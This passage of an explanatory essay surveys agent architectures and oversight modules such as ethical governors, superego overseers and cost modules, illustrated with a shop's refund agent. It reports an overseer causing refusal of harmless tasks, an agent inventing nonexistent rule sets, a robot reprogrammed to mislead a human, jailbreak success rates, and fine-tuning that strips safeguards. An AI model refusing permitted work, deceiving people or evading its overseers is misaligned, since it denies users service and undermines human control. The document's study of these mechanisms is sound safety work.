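Reflexion works when the agent can attempt the same task again and receives a reliable verdict. A refund agent usually has neither, because it closes a case once and a customer whose refund it wrongly refused may shop elsewhere instead of complaining. Without a verdict, the model can only reread its own work, which the Critic already does.

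Researchers often describe both arrangements as metacognition, a term from psychology for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of this research by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds no agreed definition and reports that the word often refers to plain reflection and revision that "only loosely aligns" with the psychology. Upreti and colleagues add that reflection and retry loops usually revise one answer and leave the rest of the run unregulated. A refund agent could improve the wording of its reply three times while still following a plan it should have dropped at the first tracking result.

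### CoALA and its four kinds of memory

Much of the vocabulary for these components comes from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which proposed a framework called CoALA. Many older cognitive architectures were production systems, sets of if-then rules with a procedure for choosing which rule to apply. CoALA treats a language model as a probabilistic production system whose rules have the form

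X → X Y

where X is the prompt and Y a possible continuation. Writing prompts is then a simple way to control the system. The rest of the framework describes the software around the model, starting with four kinds of memory:

- Working memory holds the variables for the current cycle. The scaffold builds each prompt from them and stores the parsed output there.
- Episodic memory holds records of earlier events.
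- Semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent.
- Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code.

An agent can act on the outside world or on its own memory, by retrieving, reasoning or learning (writing to long-term memory). In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. In the refund agent, call A proposes actions, call B evaluates them, a rule in the scaffold selects one and the bank executes it. Of five well-known agents the 2023 paper analyses, only Tree of Thoughts, which searches through alternative lines of reasoning, has separate stages for proposing, evaluating and selecting actions. ReAct has only the proposal stage.

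The memory types are most useful when they come with permissions. In the paper's example, a retail assistant can read and write its episodic memory of each customer but can only read the semantic memory of goods for sale. Under that rule, the refund agent's own file could not have held the line about a 60-day returns period, because the returns period is a fact about the shop rather than an event in a case. The manager would have had to edit the policy itself, where someone would have been more likely to notice the old extension in January.

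The names of the memory types provide much less on their own. Episodic and semantic memory can be two tables in the same database that differ only in what designers put in them. "Procedural memory" stretches the word "memory" furthest, because it includes the model's weights. The weights shape nearly everything the model writes, including which excuses it accepts, so a component labelled memory contains much of what determines the agent's values.

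The paper also reports that research had concentrated on adding to memory, while modifying and deleting remained "understudied". Better search probably would not have made up for the refund agent's failure to delete in January. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a game, retrieves events by how recent, important and relevant they are. A line about the length of the returns period is relevant and important to a refund, so only its age would lower its ranking.

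*MAPLE* (2026) still uses the four types of memory, which it traces to the psychologist Endel Tulving. Its design divides memory, learning and personalisation among sub-agents, and it criticises recent surveys for treating memory as a single thing.

### Grading the mechanism behind the name

Fan and Lan's review compares the mechanisms behind the labels in ten older architectures and in the modern systems they had found by 26 July 2026. It records seven fields for each mechanism, and these fields can be applied to any component, including a small one.

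Suppose the shop adds a part called Reflection to the refund agent. When staff reverse a refund, the scaffold sends the case to the model, prompts it for a lesson and adds the response to the text file.

| Field | What it records | The refund agent's Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the mechanism works on | The closed case and the text file |
| Control | What determines the next action | Scaffold code, which always stores the note |
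| Trigger | What starts it | A member of staff reverses a refund |
| Persistence | How long its effects last | Until somebody deletes the line |
| Failure | What happens when it goes wrong | Nothing: a mistaken lesson goes into the file too |
| Learning | What changes later behaviour | Extra text in later prompts, with no change to any rule |
| Resources | What limits its use | Nothing: the file can grow without end |

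The two rows that say "nothing" are the most useful to the shop, because the word "reflection" gives no hint of either problem.

Fan and Lan then assign two independent codes. The first records how a modern mechanism relates to an older one. E1 means that the modern mechanism's designers name the older architecture as a source. E2 means that the two have the same kind of state and control structure, E3 that they solve the same problem by different means, and E4 that their structures look alike but nothing suggests that one influenced the other. The numbering doesn't rank these types of relation.

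The second code is a scale of depth:

- D0: the two share an idea or a label.
- D1: the system has an operation it can call for the purpose.
- D2: it also has explicit stored state and components.
- D3: a trigger makes the system carry out the control action automatically.
- D4: results change how the system controls itself in future.

A stored reflection that is merely available to a later prompt is rated D1 or D2, and so is the refund agent's Reflection. The shop could raise it to D3 with a rule that a reversal suspends all refunds of that type until staff have looked at them. To reach D4, the shop could use the share of reversed refunds to set the amount above which staff must approve a payment.

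Fan and Lan give Reflexion itself a D4, but only for the link between feedback and later attempts. The grade is generous, because their own rules exclude storing text without a change of policy, and Reflexion stores only text. They justify it on the grounds that feedback changes what the agent later selects. To establish that, the shop would have to run the same cases with and without the notes, because a diagram can't show it.

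Four tests guard against matching a modern feature to an older mechanism just because they look similar:

- A message bus, which carries messages between components, is not a global workspace without competition for limited space and broadcast of the winner.
- A checkpoint does not reproduce Soar, an architecture in which getting stuck opens a separate subproblem. For that, a specific type of failure has to open the subproblem.
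- A handoff of a task to another agent is not a BDI intention without a lasting commitment and a rule for reconsidering it.
- A guardrail that blocks an action is not the self-monitoring of MIDCA, an architecture with a second loop that watches the first. MIDCA's second loop also diagnoses why a method failed and can replace it.

The table gives some of the grades. Each is for the deepest example that Fan and Lan found.

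| Older mechanism | Modern example | Grade | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R: past use affects how easily a memory comes back | AgeMem, which learns when to store and delete | E3, D4 | One rule linking access time to the value of the next action |
| Soar: subproblems for failures | Shepherd, which can rewind and branch a run | E2, D3 | Branches that open for specific types of failure |
| BDI: lasting intentions | BDI programs with a language model inside | E1, D3 | Reconsideration rules that work across domains |
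| Hearsay-II: blackboard with a scheduler | AutoGen and AgentScope | E4, D2 | Scheduling by the value of partial solutions |
| MIDCA: replacing a failed method | ADAS and AFlow, which redesign agents between trials | E3, D4 | Replacing the method during a run |
| ICARUS: skills built from smaller skills | GraSP, which checks and repairs each skill as it runs | E3, D4 | Proof that it works in other domains |

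Control over memory and skills has therefore advanced considerably, and the remaining gaps mostly concern how mechanisms work together. Fan and Lan may have given blackboards a low grade partly because of which systems they examined. Their list doesn't include the 2025 blackboard system LbMAS, whose control unit would arguably deserve a D3.

One person assigned the grades, and Fan and Lan call them provisional. They have prepared material for a second author to regrade every D3 and D4 claim without seeing the first grade, but they don't report that this has been done. The fields and tests are still useful because readers can apply them independently. The grades don't measure performance, so a D4 mechanism may work worse than a D2 one, and Fan and Lan ask for experiments that could show this.

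### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

People with damage to the prefrontal cortex can keep their language and factual knowledge but lose the ability to carry out a multi-step plan. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) compares language models to these patients and concludes that agents need a separate executive part, an "artificial prefrontal cortex". The comparison may describe the symptom well, but a similar symptom doesn't show that software needs to be divided into the same parts as a brain.

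An earlier project tested such a division. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, started from a more direct observation about models. A model would often propose walking between two rooms with no door between them, yet correctly reject the same route when asked about it separately. They therefore gave proposing and checking to separate calls, as part of a planner with six modules. Each module is GPT-4 with its own instructions and usually a few examples. The planner chooses a move like this:

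1. The TaskDecomposer sets an intermediate goal.
2. The Actor proposes two moves. The Monitor checks them against the rules and returns any illegal move with an explanation, and the Actor tries again.
3. The Predictor works out the position after each move. The system repeats step 2 from there, so it looks two moves ahead.
4. The Evaluator estimates how far each final position is from the goal, and the system picks the first move on the best path.
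5. The Orchestrator checks whether the system has reached the goal.

The main test was a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that used numbers in three lists instead of disks on three pegs. Mondal and colleagues also removed modules one at a time.

| System | Puzzles solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 11% | 30% |
| One call with two solved examples | 46% | 12% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 25% | 24% |
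| All six modules | 74% | 0% |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

The full planner makes far more calls than the single-call systems, and its published algorithm can require more than twenty to choose one move. Comparing it with a single call therefore doesn't separate the effect of good organisation from that of extra computation. The last row is more informative because the planner without the Monitor still used many calls to look ahead. It solved about a third as many puzzles as the full planner and made illegal moves as often as a single call did, so checking moves before the system acts on them clearly helped.

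The Monitor also has authority over the Actor, which must try again until its moves pass. The refund agent's Critic has less, because the scaffold pays the refund in the second proposal without checking it. However, the puzzle has only two rules, and a few lines of ordinary code could enforce them perfectly. So the experiment supports putting a check between proposal and action, but the check needn't be a language model.

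Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to detect conflicts, and the other modules to other brain regions. The later journal version is titled *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. But they also write that they needed the Monitor because language models break rules and invent facts, which would have justified adding it without any neuroscience. They also varied the modules by task, leaving out the TaskDecomposer when finding routes between rooms and, because of its cost, the look-ahead on a harder planning benchmark. On one of the route tasks, where the rewards moved partway through, the planner averaged 48%, compared with 54% for a single call with examples.

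### One agent or several on the same budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for computation by giving one agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens, which cover intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The questions required linking several facts in sequence, and the models came from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four models and two question sets.

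| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Planner, then workers in sequence | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| Planner, then workers in parallel | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Solvers, fact extractor and sceptic | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Several answers and a judge | 28.0 | 31.0 |

Several multi-agent designs beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the budget is too small for useful reasoning. They report that the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at budgets of 500 tokens or more. Its lead over debate at 500 tokens is only one point, so it is fairer to call the single agent simpler and no worse than to call it better. The budget may even favour the multi-agent designs, since it doesn't count the text that each extra agent has to read.

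In one of the exceptions, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions, the planner with sequential workers scored 66% and the single agent 60% at a budget of 500 tokens. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini call tends to show much less reasoning than its budget allows, while several calls together show more. Some of the apparent benefit of using several agents may therefore come from how Gemini's API handles budgets.

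They also offer a mathematical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents pass to one another. Since the messages come from the context, they can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much we can learn about one thing from another. This inequality is true, but it applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything the context contains. Real models don't, which is one reason writing out intermediate steps can help them. A message from another agent can help in the same way, by stating something already implicit in the context.

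Tran and Kiela accept part of this point. Their theory predicts that several agents can match, and sometimes outperform, a single agent that uses a long or noisy context badly. They also cite Gao and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefits of using several agents shrink as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that those benefits depend on the task.

The best recent evidence for dividing work comes from *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), which presents an agent called DOLORES. For each task, the model writes a short program rather than relying on a permanent planner or critic. The program uses ordinary code where exact rules apply, calls a model where interpretation is needed, and calls DOLORES again for any part that is still too hard. For example, to find which volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" had the most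 tie-breaks, DOLORES uses a model call to identify San Francisco and code to count the tie-breaks.

Across four benchmarks, DOLORES beat the strongest competing scaffold by 24.8% on average. In more than half of the settings, DOLORES with an 8-billion-parameter model beat every competitor with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The competing scaffolds tended to put too much work into one call, which then stopped early or produced fabricated content. The average gain alone doesn't show how much came from extra computation, but several of the tasks involved long documents or searches, where Tran and Kiela's theory also predicts that dividing the work helps.

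On this evidence, a shop has good reason to split a case when one call would have to read too much, or when a check can block an action. Giving one short case to a Planner, an Executor and a Critic that all read the same page is unlikely to help. Tran and Kiela's questions didn't involve tools or payments, though, so the shop should test its own split setup against one call on the same budget.

### Words from operating systems and workflow software

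Some designers try to avoid mental vocabulary. Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Design Patterns* that the four patterns Andrew Ng popularised in 2024 (reflection, tool use, planning and multi-agent collaboration) are too general to implement directly. They propose five subsystems based on systems theory, but these still include mental faculties, as in "Reasoning & World Model" and "Perception & Grounding", and run in what Dao and colleagues call a cognitive cycle.

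Other systems use vocabulary further removed from psychology. AIOS describes an agent platform as an operating system, with a scheduler and managers for context, storage, tools and access rights. LangGraph uses workflow terms such as checkpoint, interrupt and resume, while OpenAI's Agents SDK has handoffs, approvals and cancellations. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, keeps the Planner but surrounds it with components named for checks and limits. In his example, an agent manages the batteries of an electric vehicle fleet. A planner proposes a cause for an overheating alert, and an execution gateway checks the format of each command and runs a simulation before execution. A supervisor then either permits a reversible reduction in power or stops and calls a person.

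The choice between mental and workflow terms matters most when something breaks. Suppose the refund agent sends the customer £60 for the kettle and the server crashes before the scaffold saves a checkpoint. On restarting, the scaffold resumes from the previous checkpoint and pays again. Saying that the agent forgot the payment suggests giving it a better memory. In workflow terms, the payment request lacked an idempotency key, which an engineer can add in an afternoon. The key is a unique code that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

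Workflow terms are less helpful with the customer who wrote "I'm tempted to keep the lamp after all". The scaffold received a correctly formatted withdrawal, had permission to delete the promise, and saved its checkpoint, so every step counted as a success. "The agent misunderstood the customer" is a loose description, but it points to the call that turned the sentence into a withdrawal.

| Vocabulary | Easier to see | Harder to see |
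|---|---|---|
| Mental faculties | What a part is for, and mistakes of interpretation | Permissions, limits and recovery from crashes |
| Operating systems | Who can use which resources, and what they cost | Whether the model uses the text it receives |
| Workflow software | The order of steps, approvals and repeated actions | Whether the content of a step is true or sensible |

Operating-system terms can also mislead because they accurately describe ordinary programs, which work with exactly the values they load from memory. A language model can ignore a line in its context when it writes an answer, and this becomes more likely as the context gets longer. In a refund agent, for example, an engineer who has confirmed that the scaffold loaded the returns policy still has to test whether the policy affected the refund.

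## Conscience, governor and superego modules

A language model can ignore a rule in its prompt, so some designers put the rules in a separate component that must approve each action before it takes effect. They have named this component after conscience or Freud's superego, or called it a governor. The rest of the system works out how to reach a goal, while the overseeing component holds the values that limit what the system may do. Minsky's suppressors also block actions, but he imagined many of them, each for a particular bad idea, whereas a governor collects the prohibitions in one place, where people can read them.

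### The ethical governor, step by step

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), a survey, traces the first system for explicit ethical reasoning to a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) describe this system, the "ethical governor", in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. It is a module for armed robots that sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. They named it after the mechanical governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits, so the name implies only that the module sets limits.

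When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor does the following:

1. It turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and posts them on a blackboard.
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
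4. It checks the obligations. At least one rule must require the attack, so the robot doesn't fire just because nothing forbids it.
5. It estimates the harm. It searches through the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least damage to civilians and their property. If every combination does too much damage for a target of that importance, the robot doesn't fire.
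6. It permits or suppresses the action. If a prohibition blocked the attack, it tells the planning software and the human operator which one.

In one simulated test, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. The controller in these tests always proposes to attack an identified enemy, but the governor blocks this attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and it reports that reason.

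This rule protects the cemetery, whereas most people who object to bombing a funeral are thinking of the mourners. A prohibition applies only to the cases its wording covers, so if the soldiers had held the service in an open field, the governor would have gone on to the next check. People expect a conscience to extend to similar cases like this one.

The system's values lie in its settings for civilian casualties as well as in its prohibitions. In another test, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor chose a release position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, because the settings allowed limited civilian casualties for a target of that importance.

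### Facts that arrive from elsewhere

Arkin and colleagues built the governor as part of a project to test whether armed robots could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. They argue that a robot can process information faster than a soldier, carry more kinds of sensors and use data from many more vantage points. It can also compare more ways of attacking than a soldier normally would, and move to get a better view of a doubtful target instead of shooting.

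Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the hardest judgement is who counts as a protected civilian, and that it must be made before the governor can apply its rules. The laws of war protect civilians except while they are taking part in the fighting, and in many wars the fighters don't wear uniforms, so even people find it extremely difficult to tell who is protected.

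Arkin and colleagues concede that technology can't yet identify targets accurately in most situations, but assume that it will. Dennis and Fisher point out that the governor's test scenarios supply it with correct information from the start. The tests therefore show that the rules block the intended actions when the governor has correct information, but not how often a robot on a battlefield would have it.

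The certainty check answers part of the objection, because doubt counts against firing. It doesn't help when the robot is confidently wrong, a weakness the SOFAI controller also had with the bat-and-ball problem. If the classifier labels a farmer with a shovel as a fighter with a rifle, and its confidence is high, the farmer may die even if every later step works as designed. The failure is then in the classification or in the decision to rely on it.

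Spiegel mentions that machines already classify better than most experts in areas such as radiology, and doesn't argue that they can never make such distinctions. Better classifiers would weaken the objection. Arkin and colleagues' argument requires only that robots do better than soldiers, who misidentify people too. But testing that claim requires a comparison in which the robot has to identify its own targets.

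A recent design puts the classifier inside the governor. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, then used it to screen written descriptions of a robot arm's tasks. The governor calculates a risk score

R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

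where p is the model's estimate that the action is unsafe, U is its uncertainty, and V measures the spread between its two probabilities. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. V is largest when the model is most confident, so it also raises the score of actions that the model is sure are harmless.

The model classified about 73% of the validation examples correctly, but it labeled 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third, as acceptable. Its input is also a written description of the task rather than the scene itself, so "Hand over the knife" would get the same score whether the person reaching for it was a cook or a toddler, unless the description included that detail.

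### A counter called guilt

The Georgia Tech architecture has a second component, the ethical adaptor, for cases in which the robot does more damage than it expected. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can detect with its earlier estimate. If the difference exceeds a set margin, the adaptor adds to a number called guilt. Criticism from human operators also increases the number. The amount it adds is

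a × (β − θ)

where β is a weighted total of casualties and excess damage, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1. As guilt builds up, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first and eventually of all of them. Guilt can't go down during the mission, although an operator can override the adaptor.

Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely someone is to feel guilty. They state that the robot feels nothing, but the label "guilt" still suggests things the mechanism doesn't do. Deaths that the robot predicted accurately don't trigger the comparison, whereas a person might feel worse about a death they had foreseen. The factor a is also lower for more important missions. If β − θ is 40, the robot adds 30 points of guilt when a is 0.75 but only 10 when a is 0.25.

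Neither feature would be surprising if the number were called an "excess-damage counter". It is still a sensible safeguard, because it limits further harm before anyone has found out what went wrong. But like the governor, it depends on outside information. In the demonstration, ground troops had to report that the first bomb had killed two civilians.

### One line in an ethical robot

Putting values in one place makes them easy to find, and therefore easy to change. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The human had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and an "ethical layer" chose its actions about once a second:

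1. It listed five options: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.
2. It worked out from the human's direction of movement which button the human was heading for. It then predicted where both would end up under each option, on the assumption that the human would follow its pointing.
3. It scored each predicted outcome, and if the best and worst options differed enough, it carried out the best.

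The score for either participant was

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the participant's final distance from the wrong button. The score is close to 1 for someone far from that button and about 0.08 for someone standing on it. One line of code then turned the two scores into a total, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line.

| Version | Total score | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
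| Helpful | Human's score | Pointed out the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Robot's own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one |

The robot could mislead the human only because it could predict where the human was going and how the human would respond to advice, the same abilities that let it help. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shutting down any that failed the check, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that misuse should be prevented through law and regulation.

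The line had such a large effect partly because this ethical layer generated the options and selected the action, as well as approving or blocking it. The layer therefore controlled nearly everything the robot did in the experiment. Removing a module that can only veto would leave the robot doing whatever its controller proposed, which would be disastrous in the case of the drone at the funeral but might make little difference for a vacuum cleaner.

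Spreading values through a system does not reliably protect them either. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) cites research in which further training on only 340 examples removed the protections trained into a language model. This takes more work than editing one line, but not enough to stop anyone who has access to the weights.

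### The superego agent

In Freud's theory, the id is the source of a person's drives, the superego holds moral standards absorbed from parents and society, and the ego has to reconcile the two with reality. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term for a language model that oversees another agent. The paper calls the analogy loose and also compares the design with brain regions involved in moral judgement.

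The user picks one or more "constitutions", which are written sets of rules for, say, a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law or material suitable for schools. For each one, the user sets its strictness from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). Users can't turn off a further set of basic rules, called the Universal Ethical Floor. When the inner agent proposes a plan, the overseer checks it against all these rules and can allow it, block it, suggest a change, or ask the user.

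The superego in this system is a prompt that the user can change in a few seconds, whereas Freud's forms over years and makes a person feel guilty. "Policy checker" would describe the module about as well. The dial also makes the system look more precise than it is, because the overseer interprets the numbers itself. A proper calculation, with a weight for each rule and a threshold for serious violations, was still being planned.

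Adding rules didn't always increase control. When Watson and colleagues loaded 28 constitutions for a picnic-planning task, the inner agent used only a few of them. It also justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that did not exist.

They tested the overseer on two benchmarks. On HarmBench, which included prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 9.1% to 2.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the inner agent, and from 0.7% to 0.025% with GPT-4o. On AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks and similar harmless ones, Gemini's average harm score fell from 0.277 to 0.005. The table shows how often the agents refused.

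| Agent on AgentHarm | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 52.6% | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with overseer | 99.4% | about 75%, later 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with overseer, early version | 100% | up to 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with overseer, final version | 96.6% | 2.3% |

An overseer that blocked everything would reduce the harm score by 100%, so the 98.3% reduction means little without the last column. Even after some tuning, the overseer made Gemini refuse about half of the harmless tasks. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 such refusals by Claude and judged 11 correct, because some of the supposedly harmless tasks looked like fraud or copyright violation. This suggests that some of the refusals were justified, though Watson and colleagues were evaluating their own system.

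The final version for Claude is much more impressive, refusing far more harmful tasks than Claude did alone and no more harmless ones. Watson and colleagues achieved this by revising the written rules twice, without retraining a model. One change told the overseer to judge whether the agent should do something and to stop considering whether it could. They avoided writing rules for particular test questions, but they revised the rules after studying refusals on the same benchmark, so a fresh set of tasks would be a fairer test.

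All these tests used only the ethical floor. They support the claim that a second model with a list of basic rules can stop many harmful actions, but they don't show whether the personal constitutions or the dial work.

One of the remaining mistakes was due to missing information. The agent's task was to check a doctor's email for people who wanted illegitimate prescriptions and to "confirm all paid ones via email". The overseer classified this as fraud prevention and allowed it, possibly because it had no information about the agent's tool for sending email. A stricter rule about prescriptions might have helped, as might a list of the agent's tools.

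### Caution that no rule contained

During development, the overseer sometimes did things that its written rules didn't explain. In one case, the analysis of a plan found no conflict with the rules and returned "PROCEED", but a monitor built on an OpenAI model returned "PROCEED WITH CAUTION" for the same plan. Watson and colleagues traced the warning to a request to reveal the inner agent's reasoning, which OpenAI's models apparently treat as sensitive. They saw this less consistently with other models, which suggests that the caution came from the underlying model.

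The second case is harder to interpret. Watson and colleagues hid an instruction in one constitution for the overseer to ignore requests on a certain topic and have the inner agent write a poem about trees instead. The overseer followed the instruction at first, but began to refuse after users had triggered it several times in a short period, apparently because it treated the repetition as attempted manipulation. It followed the instruction again after the researchers edited the ethical floor to allow such overrides.

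Watson and colleagues call this "intuitive suspicion". The overseer had no written rule to distrust repeated requests, so the tendency probably came from the underlying model's training, but a sentence in the rules was enough to remove it. The overseer's values therefore lie in both its rules and its weights. The evidence is anecdotal, since Watson and colleagues don't report how often either behaviour occurred. Running the same rules and requests with several different models would show how much each model contributes.

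Mossakowski and Grass use "superego" for the values that training puts into a language model, though they consider this superego partial and fragile. In that sense, a language model acting as an overseer already has a superego before anyone gives it a constitution, so the word alone doesn't specify where the values are.

### LeCun's hard-wired costs

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture in which a cost module holds the agent's values and guides planning from the beginning, instead of vetoing finished plans. An actor module proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module gives each state a number, with higher numbers for worse states. The actor adjusts the actions to reduce the total cost, carries out the first one and then plans again.

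The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, rough equivalents of pain or hunger. Designers hard-wire them, and learning can't change them. The TC terms belong to a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so the agent can avoid states that are harmless now but lead to harm later. Another module, the configurator, prepares the others for the current task and can adjust the weights u and v.

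LeCun makes the intrinsic costs unchangeable to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting. But the critic keeps learning, and the configurator can change the weights on the costs. If it sets the weight on "don't move fast near people" close to zero for some task, that cost term is unchanged but has almost no effect. The hard-wired costs therefore only partly determine what the agent values. They are also calculated from the state that the perception and world-model modules produce, not directly from the world.

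Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the design leaves the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write intrinsic costs that would make a capable agent care about people. One of LeCun's examples is a term that makes the agent seek out joy in nearby humans. The code for that term would have to rely on something measurable, such as smiles and laughter, and an agent could produce those in ways that nobody wants.

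LeCun had already given a general answer to such worries in a public discussion in 2019. He argued that competent designers would include safeguards in the objective and keep a way to add new terms when they discovered bad behaviour they hadn't foreseen. Engineers improve most machines this way, and it works if people notice the behaviour in time and can still make the change. It is less reassuring for an agent capable enough to hide what it is doing. The costs are also unchangeable only for the agent, because the designers must be able to edit them, and anyone who gained the same access could do so too.

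### Mechanical conscience

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, criticise ethical governors for judging one action at a time, when many small violations can add up to an unacceptable result. They give each norm i a function φᵢ that is zero or more when an action satisfies the norm and negative when it doesn't. The deviation at time t is

Dₜ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

where αᵢ is the importance of the norm. If the controller proposes an action u₀, the conscience replaces it with the action u that minimises

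(u − u₀)² + ηD(u)

The first part keeps the new action close to the original, and the second penalises violations. The penalty doesn't always prevent them. Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 10 where the limit is 8, and the norm has an importance of 1. With η = 2, the best compromise is a speed of 9, which is still over the limit. The robot slows down to 8 only when η is 4 or more. The governor on the drone would have blocked a forbidden action completely, whereas this conscience weighs the violation against staying close to the original action.

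The accumulated deviation, which Batzorig and colleagues call mechanical guilt, is

G = Σ γᵗ Dₜ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and the sum runs from the start of the period. If γ is less than 1, later violations count for less. With γ = 0.95, a violation at step 50 adds only 8% as much guilt as the same violation at step 0. A supervisor who watched this number for signs of recent trouble could easily miss them, although setting γ to 1 would solve the problem.

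Both designs use the word "guilt" for a running total of harm. The drone's guilt takes away its weapons, but mechanical guilt is a score for people to read and doesn't affect how the next action is corrected. A longer-range version of the correction method plans ahead to keep future deviations low, but it has no term for past ones either.

Batzorig and colleagues tested the method on four simulated agents that had to cross a shared space to reach their goals.

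| Rules in the conscience | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent's own conduct | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also the distance between pairs | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also deadlock in the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Giving each agent its own conscience had almost no effect on near-collisions, because its norms didn't include keeping a distance from others. When Batzorig and colleagues added that norm, most of the near-collisions disappeared. This supports their point that the norms must cover interactions as well as individual conduct, but someone has to know which interactions matter and write the functions for them. They acknowledge that the method takes the norms as given, and they haven't yet compared it with existing governors.

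### What people can check in a separate module

When the rules are in a small, separate module, people can sometimes prove things about them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt part of an earlier robot as a separate "consequence engine". It simulates every available action, scores how bad the outcome would be for humans and for the robot, and keeps the actions least harmful to humans. If several remain, it picks those least harmful to the robot.

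Researchers placed a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk into it. They then checked for failures with a model checker, a program that works through every possible run. It couldn't show that the humans were always safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human in danger. It did prove, for each human, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and that there is a safe path to them, the robot will never believe that the human has fallen in.

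That proof is about the robot's beliefs, so it holds even if the simulation is wrong about where a human is going and the human falls. In the earlier experiments with physical robots, a robot that had two "humans" to protect saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Noise and starting positions affected those results, but the grid had no noise and only a finite number of positions.

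Simple modules are also easier to verify by proof. A list of rules is easy to check but may miss harm that an agent has disguised, while a language model might recognise the disguise but is far too complicated for a proof of this kind. Watson and colleagues warn that an agent may outmanoeuvre an overseer much less capable than itself. Developers could use fixed rules for actions that are easy to specify and a language model for the rest, preferably not the model that wrote the plan.

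The shop could add a governor to its refund agent in an afternoon. Before any payment, ordinary code would compare the amount with the order record and the date with the returns policy. On day 50 it would block the £900 refund, whatever the Planner and the Critic had written, and record in the log which rule it had applied. If the shop later changed the returns period, it would need to edit only the policy.

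This works only if the governor gets the returns period from the policy itself. If the scaffold takes the number from the agent's text file, which still contains the old line about 60 days, the governor will apply its rule correctly and approve the refund. The governor also has to cover every way of giving money away. If the agent has another tool that issues gift cards and nobody has connected it to the governor, a customer can receive £900 in gift cards without the governor checking anything.

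## Locating control, values and failure by test

The shop can find out what its governor controls by switching it off and rerunning old cases. The same test works on a language model's values, which people can change through its training text, the text it receives at run time, or direct edits to its weights.

### Text in training and text in the prompt

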